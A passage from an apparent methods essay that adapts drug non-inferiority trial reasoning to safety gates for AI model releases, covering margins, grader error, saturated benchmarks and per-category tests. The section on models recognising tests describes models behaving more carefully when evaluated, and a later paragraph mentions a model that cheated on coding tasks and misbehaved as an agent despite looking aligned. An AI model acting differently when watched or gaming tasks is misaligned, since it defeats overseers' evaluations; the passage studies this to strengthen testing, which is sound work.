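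A third proposed margin, M3, is narrow enough that fewer than half of the treatments that pass would be worse than the reference treatment, even if 69% of those tested were worse. With a 90% success rate, M3 would be four or five percentage points and the trial would need about 1,400 or 2,400 patients, depending on the planned power.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. If training for helpfulness tends to weaken refusals slightly, most candidates will be a little less safe than the reference model, including most of those that pass the test. A developer can check whether this was true of its past candidates. If they were usually less safe than their reference models, the developer needs a narrower margin than if they were equally likely to be safer or less safe, especially because the losses can accumulate over successive releases.

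### Margins for safety

In trials that test for harm, the margin is an increase in risk, and M1 is not used. The 30% limit mentioned earlier was the stricter of two that the FDA set for type 2 diabetes drugs. In 2007, an analysis of 42 trials linked one of these drugs, rosiglitazone, to a 43% higher risk of heart attack. The FDA consulted an outside panel in July 2008 and issued its rules that December. A later briefing, FDA (2018), reproduces them.

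A company had to compare the rates of serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, between patients taking the new drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, which rules out an 80% increase in risk. If the upper limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper limit was below 1.8.

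A looser first limit allows a drug to reach patients after a much smaller trial. The makers of semaglutide planned for at least 122 events to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.8. By the usual approximation, this gives a 90% chance of passing if the drug is harmless. Ruling out 1.3 with the same power takes about 610 events. An AI developer could similarly test a candidate model against a wider margin before a limited release and a narrower one before general release. The first users would bear the additional risk, so the wider margin would still need its own justification.

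By 2018, eight drugs had completed trials under the rules. None showed an excess of major cardiovascular events, and some reduced them. The trials did raise concerns about other harms, including more hospital admissions for heart failure with one drug and more amputations in another trial programme. The FDA announced in the Federal Register (2020) that it was withdrawing the rules because of these results and proposing a replacement.

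The replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), asks for a minimum amount of experience with the drug instead of setting a numerical limit on risk. The minimum includes 4,000 patient-years of exposure and 1,500 patients treated for at least a year (Mezher, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, 2020). Whether further trials are needed after approval would depend on warning signs in the earlier ones (American College of Cardiology, *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development*, 2021). The FDA still lists the guidance as a draft.

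The FDA was able to relax the rule because several large trials had found no increase in the risk it was worried about. This is a reasonable precedent for relaxing a gate on a particular harm after many comparisons have found no increase in it. But the precedent only partly applies to AI models, because drugs in the same class work in similar ways, while a change in training can affect a model's behaviour in ways that earlier versions gave no reason to expect.

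Tofacitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, failed to meet a safety margin in a trial that ran from 2014 to 2020. The trial compared two doses with TNF inhibitors, an established class of injected drugs. *Long-Term Cardiovascular, Thromboembolic, and Malignancy Safety of Janus Kinase (JAK) Inhibitors* summarises the results for 4,362 patients aged 50 or over with at least one additional risk factor for heart disease. According to *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events*, the company had agreed with regulators in advance that the upper limit for the hazard ratio had to be below 1.8.

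| Outcome | Tofacitinib | TNF inhibitor | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94) | Not non-inferior |
| Cancers, except non-melanoma skin cancer | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09) | Not non-inferior |

The cancer result is evidence of harm, since the whole interval lies above 1. The cardiovascular result is inconclusive because it is compatible with both a slight reduction in risk and a near doubling.

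Whether a study has a margin can greatly affect how reassuring its result sounds. *From concept to practice* describes a later study of patient records that imitated the trial and found a hazard ratio of 1.24, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.69. Its estimate was similar to the trial's, but it had no non-inferiority margin and reported no statistically significant increase in risk, which sounds much more reassuring than a failed safety trial. It would also have met the limit of 1.8, though partly because its interval was narrower.

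The tofacitinib trial had no placebo group, so it is unknown whether tofacitinib raises the risk of heart disease or TNF inhibitors lower it, as the American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) points out. This matters little when choosing between the two drugs, and the College advised against tofacitinib as a first-line treatment either way. Similarly, a developer choosing between a candidate model and the one already in use has little need to know whether the candidate adds risk or the current model reduces it.

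For safety comparisons, the EMA draft calls for a margin that is justified clinically, for example by an acceptable increase in risk, and a comparator that is usually the best available treatment. This is the closest that either regulator's general guidance comes to the rule a model gate needs.

### From drug margins to model margins

Suppose a model without safeguards complies with 60% of the harmful requests in a test set, and the reference model complies with 2%. The model without safeguards corresponds to the placebo, so M1 is 58 percentage points. If the developer followed the custom in heart trials and preserved half of the reduction, M2 would be 29 points. A candidate could then comply with almost 31% of harmful requests, more than 15 times the reference model's rate, and still count as non-inferior.

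Halving the benefit on a ratio scale, as in the pemetrexed example, is stricter but still allows about 11%. A margin of half a point would require the developer to preserve more than 99% of the reduction, and the comparison with an unprotected model provides no basis for that figure.

The rule is too loose because M1 is used to test whether the safeguards have any effect at all, which is rarely in doubt for a chat model. The EMA draft warns that a comparator's large effect does not make a large loss acceptable. The FDA similarly advises that M2 may need to be stricter when the comparator is far better than no treatment.

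M1 is still useful as an upper limit on the margin when safeguards have only a small effect. Suppose they reduce the rate of dangerous medical advice from 2.4% to 2.0%. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would be larger than the whole effect, so a candidate with no working safeguard against this harm could pass. The developer can measure the safeguards' effect by running an unprotected version of the model on the same prompts.

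The developer should choose the margin based on the harm it permits. At 100,000 requests a day like those in the test set, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 500 additional harmful responses a day. That might be tolerable if the responses are crude jokes, but not if they are usable instructions for making a poison. The developer can also start with the number of additional harmful responses it would accept and calculate the margin from that, so a limit of 50 a day gives a margin of 0.05 percentage points.

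With a margin this narrow, an unpaired test needs about 1.65 million prompts per model if both models have a harm rate of 2%. Drug researchers widen the margin when a trial would otherwise be too large. The FDA acknowledges that heart trials rarely require a new drug to preserve more than half of the comparator's benefit, even where a stricter margin would make clinical sense, because the trials would then be too large. The EMA draft calls it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin because it is achievable, and recommends admitting instead that the trial cannot show what it was meant to show.

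The EMA's position is right for a safety gate, and the developer still has a practical way to pass by making the candidate safer than the reference model. A candidate with a true harm rate of 1.5% would need only about 12,000 prompts to pass with the 0.05-point margin.

Regulators also disagree about whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a larger M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or another important benefit. The EMA draft does not allow this at the planning stage, when the advantage is only assumed, and leaves the advantage to be weighed in the final assessment of benefits and risks.

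A failed heart device supports the EMA's caution. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (Leening and Mahmoud, 2021) describes scaffolds that hold an artery open and then dissolve. They were meant to reduce late blood clots and shorten the time patients needed anti-clotting drugs, and these expected benefits justified testing them for non-inferiority against ordinary stents. Early results met the margin, but longer follow-up found more late clots. Patients also needed the drugs for longer, and the manufacturer stopped selling the scaffolds.

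Even when the advantage is real, researchers seldom explain how it relates to the margin. Leening and Mahmoud reviewed 59 recent heart trials and could identify an advantage in 41, but only a minority of those explained the margin's size in relation to that advantage. One trial tested a faster chest-pain assessment that shortened emergency visits by an hour. Its margin allowed missed heart attacks to rise to 2.67 times the expected number.

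A developer should set the safety margin without considering how helpful the candidate is expected to be, because otherwise the candidates expected to be most helpful would face the weakest safety tests.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

A margin can be a difference in percentage points, a ratio of harm rates or an odds ratio. The odds are the number of harmful responses for each harmless one, and the odds ratio divides the candidate's odds by the reference model's. A half-point difference and a ratio of 1.25 are the same margin when the reference model's harm rate is 2%, but they diverge quickly at other rates:

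| Reference harm rate | Highest rate with a margin of 0.5 points | With a ratio of 1.25 | With an odds ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.5% | 25% | 23.8% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.49% |
| 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.02% | 0.52% | 0.025% | 0.025% |

For rare harms, a fixed difference gives almost no protection. At a reference rate of 0.02%, a half-point margin allows a 26-fold increase.

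The same thing happens when a harm turns out to be rarer than expected. Leening and Mahmoud discuss a trial of artificial heart valves in which the researchers expected complications in 30.8% of patients and allowed 8.5 points more, an increase of 28%. Only 9.6% of patients in the standard group had complications, so the same 8.5 points allowed an increase of 89%. Leening and Mahmoud prefer ratio margins for this reason. The FDA also switched to a ratio margin for clot-dissolving drugs after noticing that deaths in the placebo groups were falling over time, which made the fixed 2.1-point benefit of streptokinase unreliable. The margin for comparing tenecteplase with alteplase was a ratio of 1.14.

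AI developers face this problem whenever they change the test set. If the new prompts are easier to refuse and the reference model's harm rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, a 0.5-percentage-point margin that allowed a 25% increase in harmful responses now allows them to double.

Ratios have drawbacks too. They usually require more prompts, and a ratio is undefined if the reference model gives no harmful responses. They also depend on which outcome the developer counts. If 98% of the reference model's responses are harmless, requiring the candidate to keep at least 90% of that rate lets its own rate fall to 88.2%. Its harm rate would then be 11.8%, almost six times the reference model's 2%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones only inverts it. At low harm rates, however, it is almost identical to the ratio of harm rates, which is easier to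 explain.

For most harms, it is sensible to set both a difference margin and a ratio margin and apply whichever is stricter. The difference margin limits the number of additional harmful responses when harm is common, and the ratio margin prevents a large proportional increase when harm is rare. With the margins in the table, a candidate's harmful response rate could reach 20.5% if the reference rate is 20%, but only 0.25% if the reference rate is 0.2%.

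### Who should set the margin, and when

EFSPI described each company relying on its own advisers and arriving at its own answer. A developer that sets its own margin is in the same position, and it also has a commercial reason to prefer a wide margin. The EMA draft recommends consulting experts and patient representatives, especially when clinical evidence is sparse. In 2008, most members of the FDA's outside panel favoured an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 for diabetes drugs, and the FDA's final limit was 1.3.

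A developer choosing the margin should take advice from specialists in the harm concerned and from people likely to suffer from it. Toxicologists can judge how much a partial answer about a poison would help an attacker, and child-protection workers can judge which responses put children at risk. The team launching the model should supply data on usage and testing costs but should not have the final say. Publishing the margin and the reasons for it would let outsiders see whether the developer had chosen it just to fit the testing budget.

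The developer should fix the margin before it sees any safety results for the candidate, and preferably before training begins. In the tofacitinib trial, the upper limit for cardiovascular events was 1.94, so a margin of 2.0 chosen afterwards would have turned a failure into a pass. The EMA draft strongly discourages changing a margin after the fact, because it is hard to show convincingly that the results did not influence the choice.

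The scale, the test prompts and the definition of a harmful response need to be fixed when the margin is set, since changing any of them can loosen the gate as effectively as changing the margin itself. If new evidence, such as reports of real injuries, later shows that the margin was too wide or needlessly strict, the developer can revise it for the next candidate, but the current one still has to meet the margin set for it.

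## When a passed comparison proves little

Even a strict margin offers little protection if less safe models score as well as safe ones on the test. If every test prompt is so crude that any recent chat model refuses it, a candidate that has become worse at refusing subtler requests will still match the reference model. With enough prompts, it will pass whatever margin the developer has set.

### Why flaws help a new treatment pass

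In a superiority trial, a flaw that blurs the difference between two treatments makes it harder for researchers to show that the new one is better. In a non-inferiority trial, the same flaw helps them. Schumi and Wittes warn that such trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a randomisation that fails so badly that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the old one. The two groups will have similar results however poor the new drug is, so a superiority trial would find no difference, but a non-inferiority trial would probably pass the drug.

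Imprecise measurement makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass because it adds random scatter and widens the confidence interval, so researchers have a strong reason to avoid it. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) puts more emphasis on errors that shrink the difference itself, such as patients who skip their medicine, patients who would have recovered anyway and outcomes that doctors classify wrongly. Researchers have less reason to remove these errors unless they believe the new drug is better. Similarly, an AI developer will quickly notice a noisy test that blocks good candidates, but has less reason to fix a test that makes all models look alike, because such a test causes no delays.

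### Assay sensitivity and the constancy assumption

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A superiority trial demonstrates this ability when it finds a difference, but a successful non-inferiority trial does not, because two treatments also produce similar results when neither works.

The FDA therefore looks for indirect evidence. Similar past trials must have reliably distinguished the comparator from a placebo, and the new trial must match them closely in its patients, procedures and quality. The first condition is often not met for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, because drugs known to work do not consistently beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

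The choice of patients can also remove assay sensitivity. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, give the example of malaria. Adults in regions where it is common often recover on their own, so even an ineffective drug can produce excellent results in them, though it may fail in many children.

The constancy assumption is that the comparator works as well now as it did in the trials that established its benefit. It can fail even if the new trial is flawless, for example because general care has improved or bacteria have become resistant. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) calls a decline in a drug's advantage over placebo "placebo creep". If streptokinase now reduced mortality by 1.05 percentage points instead of 2.1, a new drug could be no better than placebo and still be within the 1.05-point margin.

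When a trial has no placebo group, the only evidence that the comparator is working comes from earlier trials. Under the EMA draft, companies should compare the new trial with those earlier ones on the comparator's results, the mix of patients, departures from the protocol and missing data. If the comparator performs differently than the researchers assumed, the margin may no longer be appropriate.

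### Patients who switch treatment

Patients who switch to the other group's treatment also make the groups more alike. The standard analysis counts patients in their assigned group, whatever treatment they took. According to Mo and colleagues, when just 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

A short calculation gives the same figures. If 10% of each group take the other group's treatment, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth. In a trial with 80% power, the margin is 2.80 standard errors, so a drug that is worse by exactly the margin appears 0.56 standard errors better than it is. Its chance of passing rises to about 8%, or about 9.5% in a trial with 90% power.

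Leaving out the patients who switched can introduce a different error. Mo and colleagues discuss an arthritis trial that compared reducing the dose of a drug with continuing the full dose. In the reduced-dose group, 37% of patients stayed on the full dose because their disease was poorly controlled. In the full-dose group, 15% reduced the dose, some because their disease was mild. Excluding these patients could leave milder cases in the reduced-dose group and more severe ones in the full-dose group, which would make dose reduction look safer than it is. The investigators declared non-inferiority with a margin of 20 percentage points.

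Switching can also make the new drug less likely to pass. If patients stop taking it and take nothing instead, it looks worse.

The direct equivalent in model testing is a routing system that sends some of the candidate's prompts to the reference model. If it redirects a fifth of them at random, the measured difference again shrinks by a fifth. A developer can prevent this by recording which model wrote each response. Other faults that make models look alike are harder to notice.

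### Tests that almost every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Most of these measure knowledge or skill, but safety benchmarks have the same problem. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected the following scores from HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks run at Stanford University, where 1 is a perfect score.

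| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

If GPT-5 were the reference model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the candidate, Gemini would look slightly better on AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it scored 33 points lower. Averaging the five benchmarks reduces this gap to seven points. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous and whether they comply with unsafe ones. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page already marks it as saturated.

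A tie on a saturated benchmark can be good news if the models have mastered that kind of request, but it gives no assurance about harder ones. Suppose only 2% of the test prompts are subtle. The reference model responds harmfully to 10% of those and the candidate to 30%, and both refuse everything else. Their overall harm rates are then 0.2% and 0.6%, so the candidate can pass with a margin of 0.5 percentage points even though it responds harmfully three times as often. A margin on the ratio of the two rates would stop it, but only if the test included enough subtle prompts to measure that ratio.

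### Errors in grading

An automatic grader makes two kinds of error. It misses harmful responses, and it flags harmless ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the standard formula for how these errors change a measured rate. In terms of harm, it is:

**measured rate = true rate × share of harmful responses caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless responses flagged**

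Suppose the true harm rate is 2% for the reference model and 3% for the candidate, and the grader misses 30% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | Reference | Candidate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| Harmful responses caught | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.7 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 4.9% | 4.85% | −0.05 |
| Measured harm rate | 6.3% | 6.95% | 0.65 |

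The grader has the same error rates for both models, but its errors still shrink the measured difference to 0.65 times the true difference. That factor is the share of harmful responses it catches (0.70) minus the share of harmless ones it flags (0.05).

With a margin of one percentage point, this candidate is just unacceptable, so it should pass no more than 2.5% of the time. The actual chance depends on the size of the test:

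| Prompts per model, unpaired | Chance that this candidate passes | Chance that an equally safe candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,100 | 9% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 29% | 98% |
| 50,000 | 60% | Over 99% |

The false alarms add noise, so a small test blocks more than half of the candidates that are as safe as the reference model. Adding prompts reduces the noise but not the shrinkage, so a false release becomes more likely.

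A developer that knows the grader's error rates can shrink the margin to account for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment to a limit on a single model's failure rate. In the example, which compares two models, the margin would become 0.65 points, and the test would need about 29,000 prompts per model instead of 4,100 to keep 90% power. The error rates are also uncertain, because they are estimated from a sample of responses graded by people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both this sample and the test.

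These corrections fail if the grader makes different errors on each model. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two AI judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened these false gaps to 33 and 22 points. One method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

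In safety tests, the difference may be stylistic. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether AI judges respond to apologies, citations, length and offers to help with something else. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that an opening apology alone could shift the judges' preferences by up to 98%. In the worked example, suppose the candidate has learned to apologise before it complies, and the grader therefore catches only 40% of its harmful responses. The candidate's measured harm rate would fall to 6.05%, below the reference model's 6.3%.

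*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses to attacks, the graders were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the responses. One grader was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct harmful requests, and 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model. These figures overstate the error rate in an ordinary test, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, and those are easy to grade. But a candidate and its predecessor are likely to differ mainly on the hard cases.

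### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, and may be more careful when they do. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmarks can overstate how safely a model will act outside the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work in which adding thoughts about being tested to models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models took covert actions. Other researchers found that the direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because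 the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

If both models recognise the test equally often and behave more carefully when they do, the measured difference between them shrinks. The effect is worse if the candidate is better at recognising tests, which is plausible because this ability tends to grow with model size. Suppose the true harm rate in ordinary use is 2% for the reference model and 4% for the candidate, and both rates fall to 1% when the model recognises a test. If the reference model recognises 20% of the prompts as tests and the candidate recognises 80%, their measured harm rates are 1.8% and 1.6%, so the candidate appears safer although it causes harm twice as often in ordinary use.

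### Test prompts in the training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published test prompts with examples of good responses. A model trained on these can learn to refuse the requests in the test without becoming safer on similar ones. This usually favours the candidate, because its training data are newer and more likely to include a given test. If the candidate has learned to refuse half of the test prompts in this way, a true harm rate of 3.6% will appear as 1.8%.

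Keeping the prompts private is sensible but may not be enough. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. They suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, even if it never leaks. A model might also learn about safety tests in general from papers and online discussions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that such knowledge can make a model act more safely in tests, even if the model never mentions being tested.

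A developer can look for leaks by writing new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. If the candidate matches the reference model on the old prompts but does worse on the new ones, the old result is unreliable.

### Why old reference scores go out of date

If only the candidate is tested and its score is compared with the one the reference model got at its own release, any change in the prompts, grader, attacks, tools or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can look like a change in safety. The candidate will seem safer if the new grader misses more harmful responses than the old one, and more harmful if the attacks have improved.

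Scores can differ even when someone tries to repeat the same test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares newly computed scores with published HELM scores on 14 benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of them and 0.25 on the other four, where 1 means that the models come in exactly the same order. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the score of one unmodified model varied between servers by up to about three percentage points, which is about three times a one-point margin. Scores published by other developers are even less suitable for a non-inferiority comparison, since their test conditions may be unknown.

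The developer should therefore run both models at the same time and under the same conditions. The reference model should be a frozen copy, since a provider can update a model without changing its name. The grader should receive the responses in random order, without the models' names. Drug researchers similarly hide which treatment each patient receives, so that expectations don't affect how results are judged. The FDA warns that doctors who know every patient is receiving an active drug may tend to read blood pressure results as normal.

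Testing both models side by side makes the comparison fair, but concluding that the candidate is safe still relies on the constancy assumption, that the reference model is as safe now as it was at release. Suppose the reference model had a harm rate of 2% at release and a new jailbreak has since raised it to 20%. A candidate at 20% is non-inferior, but the original evidence that the reference model was safe no longer applies. The developer should keep the reference model's old score and compare it with the new one to detect such changes.

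### Checking the test with a less safe model

In medicine, the most direct check on assay sensitivity is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials, the trial can detect a real difference. For trials that look for a side effect, the FDA recommends that researchers ordinarily include a drug known to cause it.

For a model release, the equivalent is a deliberately less safe model. The developer tests it alongside the reference model and the candidate, and accepts the candidate's result only if the test shows that the less safe model is worse than the reference.

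Jerry Kaplan did something close to this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and then tested, among other things, whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task did not require. The table shows how much less often each version turned these down than a version trained only on correct answers.

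| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on, in points | Fall with reasoning off, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

When the models reasoned through each question before answering, the test detected no change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. The same models were much worse with reasoning off. A developer that used the 75% version as its third model would have learned that a test with reasoning on could not reveal the damage. This matters because users and businesses can often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money.

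The third model should be only slightly worse than the margin allows. If the test detects a model without safeguards that complies with 60% of harmful requests, that shows only that it can detect very large differences. Kaplan's harmful-request test had 35 questions and could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points, so it would be too imprecise for a one-point margin.

Evaluators can create a small difference of known size by replacing a random 2% of the reference model's responses with responses from the unprotected model. If people have confirmed that the reference model complies with 2% of the test requests and the unprotected model with 60%, the true harm rate rises by 1.16 percentage points. A measured increase of only 0.75 points would reveal the shrinkage in the worked example. The test needs enough prompts to measure such a small change precisely.

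A third model can show only whether the test detects the kinds of fault that the developer builds into that model. A test that detects bad medical advice may still miss sabotage of computer code. Testing an openly harmful model also does not show whether a candidate that recognises tests would hide its faults.

### Harder prompts, audited graders and realistic use

Harder prompts reveal differences that a saturated benchmark hides. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend larger tests, separate results for different kinds of item and regular replacement of old prompts. But *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that writing and checking new prompts takes so much time and money that it is hard to keep tests up to date with the models. Harder prompts also tend to produce ambiguous responses, which make grading errors more common, and they do not prevent a model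 from recognising the test.

The comparison also favours the candidate if testers collect prompts on which the reference model failed. The FDA warns of the same bias when many patients in a trial have already failed to respond to the comparator. Testers should attack both models with equal effort, or collect the prompts without using either model.

Auditing the grader means having people label a random sample of each model's responses and calculating the grader's error rates for each model separately. The sample must include responses that the grader passed as harmless, because otherwise the audit cannot find harm that the grader missed. When harm is rare, this requires labeling many responses. In the worked example, a sample of 500 responses that the grader passed from the reference model would contain only about three harmful ones. A panel of graders is a poor substitute, since *A Coin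 Flip for Safety* reports near-unanimous verdicts that were consistently wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) also recommends altering responses without changing their harmful content, for instance by adding a refusal sentence, and reporting how often the verdict changes. An audit cannot correct for prompts that miss the harm, or for mistakes that the human graders share.

Finally, the developer can test both models as people will use them, with the same system prompts, tools, filters and reasoning settings, and with prompts that resemble real requests. This makes the test harder for a model to recognise and can expose failures outside ordinary chat. In one experiment that Kaplan describes, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Further safety training made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it used tools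 to carry out tasks as an agent.

A realistic test can miss rare harms, because few ordinary requests are likely to provoke them. If the test replays old conversations, the user's later messages may also make no sense after the candidate's answers, because they were replies to the old model. If both models run behind the same safety filter, the filter can hide that the candidate is less safe than the reference. Testing only with the filter is acceptable if every user will have it, but a developer that also offers the model without the filter needs to run the comparison with and without it.

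## Deciding across many kinds of harm before counting gains

A candidate's overall harm rate can fall while one kind of harm becomes more common. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran the same automated search for successful attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma models. The share of the resulting attacks that drew a harmful response was 19.0% for Gemma 2 and 12.3% for Gemma 4, but for misinformation it rose from 16.7% to 52.8%. The overall share fell despite this rise partly because the share for cybercrime fell from 47.2% to 1.9%. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and the results varied widely, so the size of the rise in misinformation is uncertain.

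Averages can also hide differences between languages. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that handle images and text, safety improved over three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, but most in languages with plenty of training data. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that the combined result can favour a drug even if the most serious outcome has become more common.

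### The joint rule

A developer can avoid this problem by testing each protected category separately. A category can be a kind of harm, a language, a group of users or a combination, such as questions about self-harm in Hindi. The release rule then has three parts:

1. The candidate must be non-inferior to the reference model in every protected category, each with its own margin.
2. It must be superior on at least one measure of helpfulness that the developer named in advance.
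3. If it fails either condition, the reference model stays in service.

The second condition prevents the developer from accepting small losses in safety for no benefit. The third makes it practical to reject a candidate, because users still have a working model. Zhang and colleagues require the developer to keep an exact copy of the old model for this purpose. Because the copy is identical to the old model, the developer can go back to it without further testing.

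### Three ways to decide from the same results

Zhang and colleagues compare three rules for judging the categories. In terms of harm rates, they are:

| Rule | The candidate passes a category if | Effect of a noisier test |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The estimated rise in harm is within the margin | Passing depends more on luck |
| No detected harm | The lower limit of the confidence interval is within the margin | Passing becomes easier |
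| Proven non-inferiority | The upper limit of the interval is within the margin | Passing becomes harder |

Suppose a candidate is truly 20 percentage points worse than the reference model, the margin is five points and the standard error is ten points. With a one-sided error level of 5%, the candidate has a 56% chance of passing the no-detected-harm rule and a less than 0.1% chance of passing the non-inferiority test.

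They then simulated a candidate that was 2.2 points worse than the old model in one category, where the margin was two points, and eight points better in all the others. With 32 categories, such a candidate raises the average score by almost eight points. Each category had 512 test examples, and the target for false releases was 5%. The table shows how often this candidate passed in 20,000 trials.

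| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Proven non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as categories are added because it limits the chance of blocking a safe candidate rather than the chance of passing a harmful one. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 32 categories, the rule divides the 5% by 32 and tests each category at about 0.16%. With only one category, the rule blocks the candidate if the estimate is about 1.6 standard errors beyond the margin. With 32, an estimate has to be almost three standard errors beyond it. The harmful category in the simulation was truly only about 0.2 standard errors beyond the margin, so the rule almost never detected it.

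This candidate was only just unacceptable, so it is a hard case for the no-detected-harm rule. But by the same calculation, a candidate five points worse in one of the 32 categories would still pass the rule about a third of the time.

### Why every category can use the full error level

Researchers who run many tests usually make each one stricter, because more tests mean more chances of a false positive. The joint rule doesn't need this correction for its safety tests. The proof is short:

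1. A false release is possible only if the candidate is unacceptably worse in at least one category. Suppose that one such category is self-harm.
2. The developer releases the candidate only if it passes every test, including the one for self-harm.
3. The candidate has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the self-harm test.
4. Its chance of passing all the tests cannot be higher than its chance of passing that one, so it is also at most 2.5%.

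The argument holds for any number of categories, however their results are related. Statisticians call this kind of test an intersection–union test.

The proof covers only the release decision. If the developer also publishes 32 confidence intervals and wants to be 95% sure that all of them contain their true values, it has to widen them.

Helpfulness is different because one success is enough. According to the FDA, a drug that can succeed on any of ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, has about a 22% chance of at least one false positive. A developer with several measures of helpfulness should therefore divide the error level by the number of those measures. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of an online experiment with two measures of success and ten that must not get worse. Dividing a 5% error level by the two success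 measures leaves 2.5% for each, whereas dividing it by all 12 measures would leave 0.4%.

One of Schultzberg's arguments for this does not apply to safety. Schultzberg counts shipping a change as correct if it really improves a success measure, even if a test wrongly cleared another measure that got worse. A safety gate should stop a model that is truly better at programming but unacceptably worse on self-harm. The conclusion still holds because the four-step proof does not depend on this argument.

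### Why safe candidates fail more often

Requiring a pass in every category makes the gate harder for safe candidates too, since each test is another chance to fail by bad luck. If a candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that with ten such tests, the chance of passing all of them is below 11%.

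Zhang and colleagues simulated this with a candidate that was one point better than the old model in every category, again with a two-point margin. It passed this often:

| Examples per category | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

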